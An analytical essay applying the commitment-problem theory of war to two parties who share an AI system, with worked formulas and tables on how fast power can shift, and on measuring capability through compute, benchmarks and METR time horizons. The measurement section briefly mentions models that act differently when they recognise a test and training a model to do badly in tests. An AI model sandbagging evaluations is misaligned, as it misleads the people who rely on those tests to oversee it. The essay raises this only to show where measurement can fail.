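# Pacing capability gains to keep agreements over a shared AI stable

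## How a jump in capability can break an agreement over a shared AI

A shared AI is an AI system that several parties hold jointly and whose objectives they have agreed on. No such system exists yet. AI systems keep getting more capable, and a gain in capability may help one party more than the others. Pacing means limiting the size and speed of these gains so that every party still does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

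Two parties, A and B, which could be companies or states, pay equally for a shared AI and have agreed that it will spend half its working time on each party's projects. The computers are in B's buildings, though, and B employs the engineers who maintain them. A has a copy of the current model.

A and B are the AI's principals, the people, companies or states whose wishes it should serve. Each has an outside option, which is what it could secure by breaking or leaving the agreement. If A left today, it could take its money and its copy of the model to another host and carry on alone. B could carry on alone with the machines and the staff. Both would do worse than they do together, because they would have to run everything twice, would lose months of work in the move and would probably spend a lot on lawyers. A party's breakdown cost is what it loses if the agreement breaks instead of holding.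 A party's power is the share of the AI's total value that it could secure by breaking the agreement, before subtracting its breakdown cost.

At the start, A and B have about equal power. Then B's engineers finish a more capable model. It needs fewer people to run it, does part of the work of designing its successor, and sits on computers that B can lock. A's old copy is now less valuable, and B could more easily do without A's money. With each generation, the share that B could take by acting alone goes up and A's goes down, even though nobody has cheated and the written terms haven't changed. B is the rising party and A the declining party. A step is any discrete change of this sort, such as a new model generation or a transfer of control, for instance if A handed B the only other set of access keys.

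### Why a promise does not settle it

Suppose both sides can see that the next generation will be a large step. B wants A to stay, so it promises A half of the AI's time for good. A has reason to doubt the promise even if it thinks B is sincere. Once the new model is running, B can ask to renegotiate, and it will only need to offer A more than A could get by leaving, which by then is very little. So A compares staying, on terms that will get worse after the step, with leaving now, while its copy is current and its money still counts. If the terms would worsen enough, A leaves, and both sides end up worse off than if the equal split had lasted. This is a commitment problem, because the rising party cannot bind itself today to keep generous terms once it is stronger.

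The argument comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) reasoned that because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He found two explanations that he thought held up for why they fail to reach one. The sides may hide how strong or determined they are, bluff, and misjudge each other. Or they may know everything about each other and still fail, because one of them will later have a reason to go back on the deal.

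A and B are in the second situation, and this matters for anyone who designs such an agreement. Audits and inspections help with the first trouble. They do much less for the second, because A already knows what B will be able to do and B knows that A knows. (Real partners would probably have both troubles at once, and Fearon allows that hidden motives can make a commitment problem worse.)

Fearon also argued that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. It need not expect a later attack, as is commonly assumed. In his example, the war over Kuwait, even an Iraq that had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining leverage over oil. Similarly, A could have reason to break the agreement without fearing that B will steal the AI. It would be enough for A to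 expect a polite request from B, a month after the new model arrives, to review the division of working time.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but his own reading of 1914 is more careful. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made them much readier to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. The mechanism seems to deserve the same weight in an AI agreement. An approaching jump in capability makes A readier to leave, and a quarrel over money or security may then lead it to do so.

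Robert Powell, another political scientist, made the idea general. His article *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) found the same mechanism in models of quite different conflicts, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, set out what those conflicts have in common:

- The parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions of it.
- Each of them can use some form of power to lock in a share.
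- Using that power destroys part of the stream.
- The amounts that the parties could lock in change over time.

Nothing in this list requires an army. The models that Powell drew together cover coups and civil wars, but also political parties that write rigid policies so that their successors cannot undo them. A and B fit the list too, though their agreement would end in a walkout rather than a war. This fit is an inference, since the models assume rational parties with full information and nobody has observed the mechanism between the owners of a shared AI.

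The first condition is also a reason the comparison with war may be too pessimistic for two companies in one country. Unlike states, they have a court above them that can make them keep their word. Powell compares the situation with a contract dispute, in which both sides would rather pay for arbitration than for a trial, but only if the arbitration binds the loser. If a court could order B to keep giving A half of the AI's time, and could enforce the order quickly even though B holds the machines and the expertise, the commitment problem would shrink or vanish. A court that takes three years would not help A much if a model generation lasts only one.

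A damaging step can also come from sources other than new model generations. Powell showed that two other causes of war work in the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. If whichever party locks the other out first keeps nearly everything, then each day A spends talking gives B a chance to move, so deciding to keep negotiating itself shifts power. The other arises when the parties are negotiating over a source of strength. According to Fearon, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Similarly, A's spare set of keys may be worth little in itself, but giving it up could change every later negotiation.

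### Why small steps can keep the peace

B's one good way to keep A in the agreement is to compensate A now for what A will lose later. B could let A have seven-tenths of the AI's time until the new model arrives, or all of it. But Powell explains in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the most a rising party can credibly offer is everything there is to share today, plus whatever the other side will still be able to secure for itself tomorrow. If the coming step in capability is small, a larger share today covers A's small loss. If the step is large, even the AI's whole output until the new model arrives may be worth less than what A could lock in by leaving at once, in which case A leaves.

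Pacing keeps each shift in power small, so that concessions now can compensate a party for being weaker later. The parties can then go through many shifts without reaching a point where breaking up is better. Powell formulated an exact test that compares the size of a shift with the surplus the parties gain by staying together.

Fearon's 1996 model of two states bargaining over territory shows how a jump in power can lead to war. In the model, whichever state holds more territory is more likely to win a war. As long as a small transfer of land changes the odds only a little, the states never fight, because the rising state keeps asking for a bit more and the other never gains by refusing. But if the territory includes a mountain pass, a small transfer there can change the odds sharply. If the bargaining reaches the pass and the states care enough about the future, they go to war. In Fearon's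 version, even a tiny jump could cause this. Powell traced that result to an assumption that makes the damage from war almost negligible compared with a long future. He showed that if war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake, only a fairly large jump is dangerous. So an agreement over a shared AI can survive some unevenness in capability gains if its breakdown would destroy a substantial share of what is at stake.

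Small steps have to come far enough apart for A to respond and for B to pay in between, because two small steps in one night amount to a large one. Even then, pacing can keep an agreement in place while its terms move in B's favour. In the land model, the declining state loses a little ground every round and stays at peace only because it never finds the latest loss worth fighting over. If A wants its half to last, it also needs a court, its own computers, or something else that stops its power from declining.

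B can have a selfish reason to slow its own rise, because otherwise it may lose A's cooperation while it still needs it. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may spare it an attack. He interpreted the old European custom of compensation in this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did.

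Powell himself points out a weakness in the theory. His condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and a party that sees its power slipping can usually respond. States can spend more on arms and less on consumption, and A could hire engineers and rent computers. The danger may therefore be slight in ordinary times. But if AI systems take over much of the work of building more capable AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement, B could gain more in one generation than A could offset by hiring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that the models of the AI company Anthropic were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding concerns one developer's progress, and how much of such a gain would turn into power over a partner depends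 on who holds the machines.

A and B could pace the shift in power between them in four ways. Staged release opens a finished system to one group after another, or adds one function after another, to spread its effect on power over time. A pacing rule binds both parties to a limit on how fast they may develop or use capabilities. Stepwise transfer of authority hands over control of the AI in portions rather than all at once. Phased implementation divides the agreement itself into stages, as arms-control treaties do, and each party carries out its next duty after seeing the other carry out its previous one.

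### Three things that pacing can be for

People want slower AI development for different reasons. Most want it for safety, so that there is time to check whether a new system does what its makers intend and to fix it if it does not. Some want to give laws, schools and labour markets time to adapt. A and B need it for a third reason, stability between parties, which hardly comes up in the public debate.

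In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories warn that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and say that industry, government and society may need the option to buy time. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote in a comment printed with the statement that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt.

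Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used both arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In November, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. The case for this period also rests on safety, since its purpose, according to The Straits Times, is to slow recursive self-improvement.

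The reasons given for the public measures of 2026 were safety and adaptation. The idea that they could also help keep a bargain between A and B is an inference, and their limited record cannot show that they would.

Two sources discuss relative power, but neither concerns an agreement over a shared AI. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants to keep a lead over a rival, with no joint agreement for that lead to upset. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is closer in theory. It applies Fearon's commitment problem to states racing towards superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them gets there. However, those states run separate programmes and have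 no shared AI to divide.

A slower and smoother advance tends to serve all three aims, but some changes affect one aim much more than another. A rapid gain that left A's and B's shares of power unchanged would worry a safety researcher but do little harm to the agreement. Moving the computers from neutral ground into B's buildings could end the agreement, even though it adds no capability. Suppose a waiting period delays a large step from January to March without making it smaller. The engineers gain two months of testing, but on the last day of February A faces the same choice it would have faced on the last day of December, unless it has used the two months to build up a position of its own.

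## Working out how much power can shift, and how fast

A will leave the agreement if leaving now is worth more to it than the best terms B can credibly offer it for staying. Comparing these two amounts gives a limit on how far A's power can fall within a given time before the agreement becomes impossible to keep. Powell derived such a limit for a single period. The multi-year limit used below extends his reasoning but is unpublished, so it deserves less trust than his, though the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

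### What A gets by leaving and by staying

Let the total value of everything the AI will produce from today onwards be 1, with later output counting for less. If the yearly discount factor, *d*, is 0.9, output due in a year is worth nine-tenths of the same output today. Assume for now that the AI produces the same amount every year. Then the first year's output is worth 1 − *d*, or a tenth of the total in this example, and the first *n* years' output is worth 1 − *d*ⁿ. At any later date, the output still to come is also worth 1 when the parties value it at that date.

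A's power is *p* and its breakdown cost is *a*. If A leaves now, it gets:

*p* − *a*

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and each side's breakdown cost is 0.05. A would get 0.55 by leaving and B would be left with 0.35. Together they would have 0.90, so they save 0.10 by staying together. Powell calls this saving the bargaining surplus. (A starts out a little stronger than B here, so an equal split would not hold A even if nothing ever changed.)

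Now suppose that A stays, and that over *n* years its power falls from *p* to *p*ₙ. The most B can do for A in those years is to hand over all of the AI's output, which is worth 1 − *d*ⁿ. After that B is stronger and could secure 1 − *p*ₙ − *b* by breaking the agreement, where *b* is B's breakdown cost. B would never accept less than this, so A cannot count on more than the remainder, *p*ₙ + *b*. Seen from today, that remainder is worth *d*ⁿ times as much. Staying is therefore worth at most:

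(1 − *d*ⁿ) + *d*ⁿ(*p*ₙ + *b*)

If *p* − *a* is larger than this, A leaves. Rearranging the terms gives the limit. No peaceful path exists if A's power falls within *n* years by more than:

[(1 − *d*ⁿ)(1 − *p*) + *a*] / *d*ⁿ + *b*

Both breakdown costs raise the limit, because a party with more to lose from a break will put up with more. A longer period also raises it, because B has more years of output with which to compensate A. The limit includes the factor 1 − *p* because A could already secure a share *p* of each year's output on its own, so only the rest can compensate it for its decline. This makes A harder to compensate if it starts out strong.

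When *n* = 1, this is Powell's condition in different notation. He takes what the rising party could lock in next period, discounts it, and subtracts what that party could lock in now. If the difference exceeds the bargaining surplus, bargaining breaks down.

If the change happens overnight, there is no output to hand over in the meantime, so the limit shrinks to *a* + *b*, or 0.10 in the example. Powell's model, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake, gives nearly the same limit. If that fraction is a tenth and the states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, a shift of more than about 0.11 in the probability of winning leads to war.

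Patience makes things worse here, although it helps in many other cooperation problems. The one-year limit would be 0.21 if *d* were 0.8, but only 0.12 if *d* were 0.95. The more patient A is, the more it cares about the poor terms it will have permanently, and the less a generous year or two makes up for them.

### A fall of 0.30 in one, three or five years

In an example with the same figures, B's progress will eventually halve A's power, from 0.60 to 0.30. The parties could let this happen in one year, in three yearly falls of 0.10, or in five yearly falls of 0.06. The table compares the limit with A's total loss of power by the end of each year.

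| Years elapsed | Limit on the total fall | One fall of 0.30 | Three falls of 0.10 | Five falls of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a single fall, the agreement fails immediately. Even if B gave A everything in the first year and the best credible terms after that, staying would be worth 0.415 to A, while leaving would be worth 0.55.

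Each of the three falls of 0.10 is well below the one-year limit, which starts at 0.15 and rises a little as A gets weaker, so a designer who checked only one year at a time would have approved this schedule. The first two falls together also pass, but only just. Over three years, however, A loses 0.30, which is more than the limit of 0.27. Staying is worth at most 0.526 to A, so A leaves at the start.

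The first year also decides whether A leaves. If A stayed through that year, its power would be 0.50, and the two remaining falls would pass every test. A can see that this is its only good chance to leave, which would probably make the first year tense.

The five falls of 0.06 pass. They add up to the same 0.30, but B has five years of output to compensate for it.

This is why splitting a fall into smaller steps doesn't help A unless the whole process also takes longer. Suppose B replaced one yearly release with twelve monthly ones, splitting the single fall of 0.30 into twelve falls of 0.025. Each fall would be well within the one-month limit of about 0.10, but A would still lose 0.30 over the year, against a yearly limit of 0.15.

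### Terms that would keep the five-year path

Passing the five-year test would be of little use unless some division of the AI's output could keep both parties in the agreement the whole time. In the example, one such division gives A 92 per cent of the output for five years and 30 per cent from then on. The table gives A's position at the start of each year.

| Start of year | A's power | A gets by leaving | A gets by staying | Most A can get before B would leave |
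|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.554 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.513 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.468 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.418 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.362 | 0.41 |
| 6 and later | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.35 |

In every year, both A and B do better by staying in the agreement than by leaving. B gets 8 per cent of the output for five years and 70 per cent afterwards. At the start, this is worth 0.446 to B, compared with 0.35 if the agreement broke, so B takes nearly all of the surplus and A is only slightly better off than it would be alone. Other divisions would also work, and some would give A more.

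Real partners might not be able to offer such strange terms, though. B has its own projects and its own staff to pay. If B insisted on always keeping at least a fifth of the output, A would get at most 80 per cent. A needs about 84 per cent during the five years, so the five-year path would fail even with the best later terms A could hope for. A party that wants to know whether a schedule is safe should therefore replace "all of the output" in the formula with the largest share its partner could actually give up.

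The most dangerous assumption for this subject is probably that the AI produces the same amount every year. A shared AI that keeps improving should become more valuable, so B would have to compensate A in the early years, when the output is worth less, and would receive its larger share later, when the output is worth more. The formula can account for this by multiplying *d* by the yearly growth factor, as long as power and breakdown costs remain shares of the AI's value at the time. If the value of the output grows by 5 per cent a year, the five-year limit drops from 0.41 to 0.25, and the schedule of five falls no longer passes. At 8 per cent, the limit drops to 0.17. Faster growth gives the parties more to share but makes it harder for B to compensate A for a given fall in power.

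### Slow shifts and late breakdowns

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) supports the idea that a slow decline can also end an agreement. Krainin studied power shifts over any number of periods between two states with full information. He found a condition that guarantees war in more cases than earlier work had shown, including some in which power shifts relatively slowly but persistently. He saw this as a link between bargaining theory and Power Transition Theory, an older approach that emphasises long-term changes in the strength of states.

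The three falls of 0.10 are a small case of the same kind. Anyone modelling a real dispute should prefer Krainin's condition, which is the published one, to the formula above. The formula's advantage is that a negotiator can work it out by hand.

Krainin also found that a shift which causes war may do so only after a delay. Suppose A's power will stay at 0.60 for three years and then fall to 0.30 during the fourth. Measured from today, A loses 0.30 in four years, which is within the limit of 0.34. But A can take its share of the output for three years and reconsider just before the fall. At that point it faces a loss of 0.30 within one year, so it leaves. Both parties may prefer this to an immediate break, since each puts off its breakdown cost for three years and benefits from working together until then.

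So the parties have to run the test not only at the signing but from every later starting date, and for every length of time, because an agreement that has gone well for three years could still fail in the fourth. If the test fails in any of these cases, the agreement cannot last to the end. If B's power is due to fall at some point, they should also run the test with A and B swapped.

### If B sets the terms afterwards

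The formula is based on the most A could get after the shift, *p*ₙ + *b*, which would leave B with no more than it could have by breaking the agreement.

Fearon assumed the opposite in his 1995 model of preventive war. There the rising state makes a demand in every period, and the declining state can only accept it or fight. Once the power has shifted, the rising state asks for so much that the other is just willing to give in. Applied to A and B, this means that A can expect only *p*ₙ − *a* later on, exactly what it would get by walking out. The limit then becomes:

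(1 − *d*ⁿ)(1 − *p* + *a*) / *d*ⁿ

With *n* = 1, this is Fearon's condition, except that he sets the stakes in each period, rather than the total stakes, to 1. B's breakdown cost no longer appears in it. When B had to leave A satisfied, A benefited from B's fear of a breakdown, but a party that dictates the terms keeps the whole surplus.

The limit is lower by *a* + *b*, whatever the length of time. In the example, the one-year limit drops from 0.15 to 0.05 and the five-year limit from 0.41 to 0.31. If B can dictate terms only after the five years, the schedule of five falls still passes narrowly. If B can dictate new terms every year, the schedule fails in the first year, because A loses 0.06 and the limit is 0.05.

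Six equal falls of 0.05 would just about pass. B would have to give A all of the output in the first year and 5 percentage points less each year, down to 75 per cent in the sixth. From the seventh year on, A would get a quarter of the output.

Even a single extra year shows how much depends on the clause that sets who may propose new terms and what happens if the other side refuses. The parties could easily treat that clause as routine. If B may make take-it-or-leave-it offers every year, the parties should plan with the lower limit. An arbitrator whose rulings both sides would obey could move them part of the way back towards the higher one.

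Fearon noticed that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If A could bind itself now to leave later rather than accept worse terms, B would gain nothing by using its new strength to ask for more, and A would have no reason to leave early. But A's promise to leave is about as hard to believe as B's promise to stay generous, because B knows that when the time comes, A will prefer a poor share to a costly separation.

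### Whether large shifts are really enough to cause a breakdown

The political scientists Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object to the whole theory in *The Armed Peace*. They argue that large, rapid shifts of power are not sufficient to cause war, and that peace fails because the parties cannot credibly threaten each other with enough punishment. The size of a shift depends on what the parties would do after a break as well as on their weapons.

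They began with a gap in the older models, which explain war by states' inability to trust each other's promises but don't explain why states ever stop fighting before one of them is destroyed. By their count, 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory for either side. The test above has a similar gap because it treats leaving as final, while A and B might well resume negotiations after a few unpleasant months.

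In their model, war is a series of battles. Two players each have resources and dispute a prize. In every round they can divide everything they have between them, and then each decides whether to attack. Both lose something in a battle, and either may collapse, leaving the survivor with what remains. A player who attacks while the other holds back cannot collapse in that battle. Any peaceful division must therefore make a surprise attack unattractive, which is possible only if the attacker expects enough fighting afterwards.

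The strongest possible threat is to fight until one side has nothing left. Leventoğlu and Slantchev worked out when even this would fail to keep the peace. Call the chance of a collapse in any one battle *q*, and the largest number of battles that the players' combined resources would allow *T*. Then war is certain if:

*q*²(*T* − 1) + (1 − *q*)ᵀ > 1

In the example, each player starts with 30 units and loses 1 in every battle, the prize is worth 12, and *q* is 0.18. At the start there are 72 units in all, enough for 36 battles, and the left side comes to 1.135. There is so much to win that the players attack even if doing so is certain to start a fight to the finish. The figure first drops below 1 in the sixth round, after the battles have used up enough units.

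From then on, the threat of total war would keep the peace, but neither player believes it because both know they would rather settle at the next good opportunity, in the thirteenth round. A surprise attack in the seventh round therefore risks only a few more battles, so the players keep fighting. If neither collapses first, they make peace after 12 battles with 48 units left. They have lost 24 units fighting over a prize worth 12, and an equal split leaves each with 24, less than it had before the war.

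The example shows that wanting peace can make peace harder to reach, but it weakens the test less than the headline claim suggests. Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe their own condition as analogous to Powell's, and when it holds, war is certain however strong the threats. A large enough shift in power is therefore still sufficient for a breakdown, provided that "large" is measured against the worst the parties could do to each other.

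Powell's 2004 article also allowed for the parties' choices. As he later summarised it, he proved that some waste is unavoidable if the condition holds somewhere along every path that avoids waste. A dangerous step on one path therefore does not make waste unavoidable if the parties can take a path without one. This is encouraging for A and B, because pacing is a way to choose another path. It also means that a failed test applies only to a particular schedule and a particular set of losses from a breakdown, and the parties may be able to change both.

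The objection does apply to schedules that pass the test. In the sixth to twelfth rounds of the example, Leventoğlu and Slantchev's version of the test no longer rules out peace, but the players still fight because they would not carry out the threats on which peace depends. Similarly, A and B should count as breakdown costs only what a break would really cost them. Both might say that a walkout would mean years of lawsuits and two separate sets of computers, while privately expecting a new deal within a month. The true costs may then be nearer 0.01 than 0.05. With 0.01 on each side, the schedule of five falls fails after two years, because A would have lost 0.12, slightly more than the limit.

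### Other reasons why a schedule that passes can fail

In the formula's simple setting, if a schedule passes from every starting date and over every length of time, there is at least one way to divide the output that both parties always prefer to a break. They still have to find that division, agree on it and stick to it. Hidden information can prevent this, as can several things the formula leaves out.

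An advantage in moving first can make an agreement unstable. Suppose that whichever party breaks the agreement by surprise secures 0.06 more than its power would otherwise secure, and the victim 0.06 less. Striking first is then worth 0.12 more than being struck, which exceeds the surplus of 0.10, so no division can satisfy both parties, even if the AI's capability never changes. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, though each could shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

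He doubted that the extreme case occurs often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, he found none who reasoned that one side would attack no matter how the dispute was settled. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to resolve by leaving less room for a deal. Similarly, a first-move advantage of only 0.02 lowers the test's one-year limit from 0.15 to about 0.11.

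Guarding against a partner also costs money. Powell pointed out that most models of war include the cost of fighting but not the cost of deterrence. A state that has to arm heavily every year may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would be cheaper. According to Powell, President Eisenhower appears to have weighed this in 1953, when he considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. A and B might pay for spare computers, backup staff and inspectors solely to protect themselves from each other. If this took 5 per cent of the AI's output every year, and separating would end the expense, the one-year limit would fall from 0.15 to about 0.09.

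The formula treats A as a single decision-maker, but A may be a company whose chief executive, board and investors want different things. Powell sketched a model in which a state contains two factions, and the governing faction is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. That faction may choose war even though the state as a whole would do better with the settlement, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. The other faction would willingly compensate it for keeping the peace, but cannot be trusted to do so after taking power. A chief executive who expects to lose the job under the new terms, and to be seen as a hero for leading a walkout, is in much the same position.

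Finally, nobody knows how much the next model generation will shift power. Powell's general condition allows for random shifts, and a party that cares only about averages can use the expected fall in place of a known one. A one-in-four chance of losing 0.40, and otherwise nothing, is an expected fall of 0.10, so it passes the one-year test. But the expected fall applies only if A has to decide before it knows the outcome. If test results in January show that the large jump is coming and the new model starts work in June, A faces a fall of 0.40 and has five months to leave. A cautious party might leave even before the test results arrive.

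Each of these corrections lowers the limit, some by a third or more. A schedule that passes by only 0.01 should therefore count as a failure, especially since A and B must estimate A's power and could easily be wrong by more than that.

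## Choosing what to pace and measuring it

The limits in the worked example, such as 0.15 over one year and 0.27 over three, apply to A's power, which nobody can measure directly. A and B would have to break the agreement to find out what each could take. They can, however, count computers, test models and check who holds which keys. A pacing rule has to limit one or more of these stand-ins for power, and it protects the agreement only as long as power rises and falls roughly with them.

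### From computers to power

B uses computing power to train a model, which makes the model more capable. B then puts the model to work, and the more of the work the model does, the better B could manage without A. Steady growth at one of these stages can produce a jump at the next.

A better training method, for instance, can raise capability quickly without many more computers. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The reasoning models raised the best score on it from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September. Epoch AI found that models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so at their pace the same gain would have taken 13 months. The margin of error around the September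 score runs from 133 to 138, so the gain may have been only about half as large.

In a more gradual case, METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). A rule that kept training compute growing at its old rate would probably have done little to prevent the acceleration.

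How much B can do with a capable model also depends on how reliable and cheap it is. If a model fails one time in five, B needs people to check its work. Once it fails rarely enough for B to stop checking, B might hand over a whole department's work within a month, even though the model's test scores have risen only a little. A fall in cost can have a similar effect. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If the lower cost means each task needs less computing, B could run three copies of the model with the computing power it used to need for one.

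A high score on the index does not yet mean that a model can work independently. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that top the index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The last link, from useful work to power over a partner, is probably the most abrupt. Suppose B needs A's engineers for ten jobs, and the shared AI learns to do one more of them every quarter. After nine quarters B still cannot run the system alone, because somebody has to do the tenth job, and A's bargaining position may look much as it did at the start. A quarter later B needs nobody from A. (The drop would be less sudden if B could hire someone else for the tenth job.)

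### Four ways to measure capability

A and B could base a pacing rule on any of the following measures, or on several together.

| Measure | What it captures | How a party could game it | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The machines and electricity that go into a model | Improve the training method, or count part of the work as something else | It has no ceiling, but the same compute buys more capability as methods improve |
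| Epoch Capabilities Index | General ability across many benchmarks | Train for the benchmarks, or keep the best model out of the tests | When models get nearly everything right, unless Epoch AI adds harder tests |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task that a model can complete | Train for the same kind of task, or pick favourable settings | Above about 16 hours with the current tasks |
| Threshold tests | One particular ability, such as breaking into a network | Train the model to do badly in tests | As soon as a model passes |

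Training compute predicts capability poorly, but A can observe it early. A large run occupies many chips for a long time, so A can learn about it before B has a stronger model to use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests regulating what companies use their compute for. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work whose results it publishes. Auditors would check the shares, and the government would adjust them after measuring what the models can do. The paper calls these measures imperfect proxies for risk, which it aims to reduce. A and B would use them as proxies for power, and nobody has tested how well they work for that.

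The index is imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of 3 points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. If A and B agreed on a maximum of 7 points a year, that error would be almost half the yearly allowance, so they could disagree in good faith about whether B had broken the rule.

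The choice of data also matters. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated that scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the estimate from Anthropic's data may be higher because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

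METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, where length is the time a person would need. The horizon depends heavily on the probability chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80 per cent figure more useful for deciding how much work to give a model without review, which is close to what A needs to know about B.

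METR had few long tasks to test models with. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours by May. A rule based on this measure would therefore need longer tasks before it could limit the strongest models.

Threshold tests can come closest to measuring power if the parties choose the right abilities, but they are hard to apply when a model is near the threshold. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated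 a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If an agreement set a strict limit of 2, A and B could fight over a difference of 0.03 that neither can measure. They would do better to slow down gradually as the readings approach the threshold.

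A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so a low score could mean that it lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not show it. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Even an honest comparison of two models involves choices that a party could exploit. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used, according to IBTimes UK. The two models also ran at different effort settings. A and B should settle such details in the contract, before either has seen results it might want to defend.

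They also need a separate record of who controls the machines, the access keys and the staff. None of the four measures covers these.

### Jumps beneath a smooth index

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch index has risen almost linearly, by 14 to 16 points a year depending on the dates and the edition of the data. The gain in mid-2026 looks quite typical of this trend. The best model scored 158.6 in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

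During the same six months, the best like-for-like score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, all of which people can solve. The foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different set-up, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models went within one generation from failing to finish long attacks on simulated computer networks to completing them.

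The index stays smooth because it combines many tests, and models improve on different tests at different times. Part of the jump on a single test may come from the test itself. If most of its puzzles are about equally hard, a model that is slightly too weak will fail nearly all of them, and a slightly stronger one will solve most. That is a fair reason not to panic about one score, but a small gain in ability can also produce a large jump in power. An attack that gets through nine-tenths of a network's defences may achieve nothing, while one that gets through all of them could let B past the controls that protect A's share. Solving puzzles gives B no power over A, so a jump on ARC-AGI-3 would matter to A mainly as a sign that other abilities might jump too.

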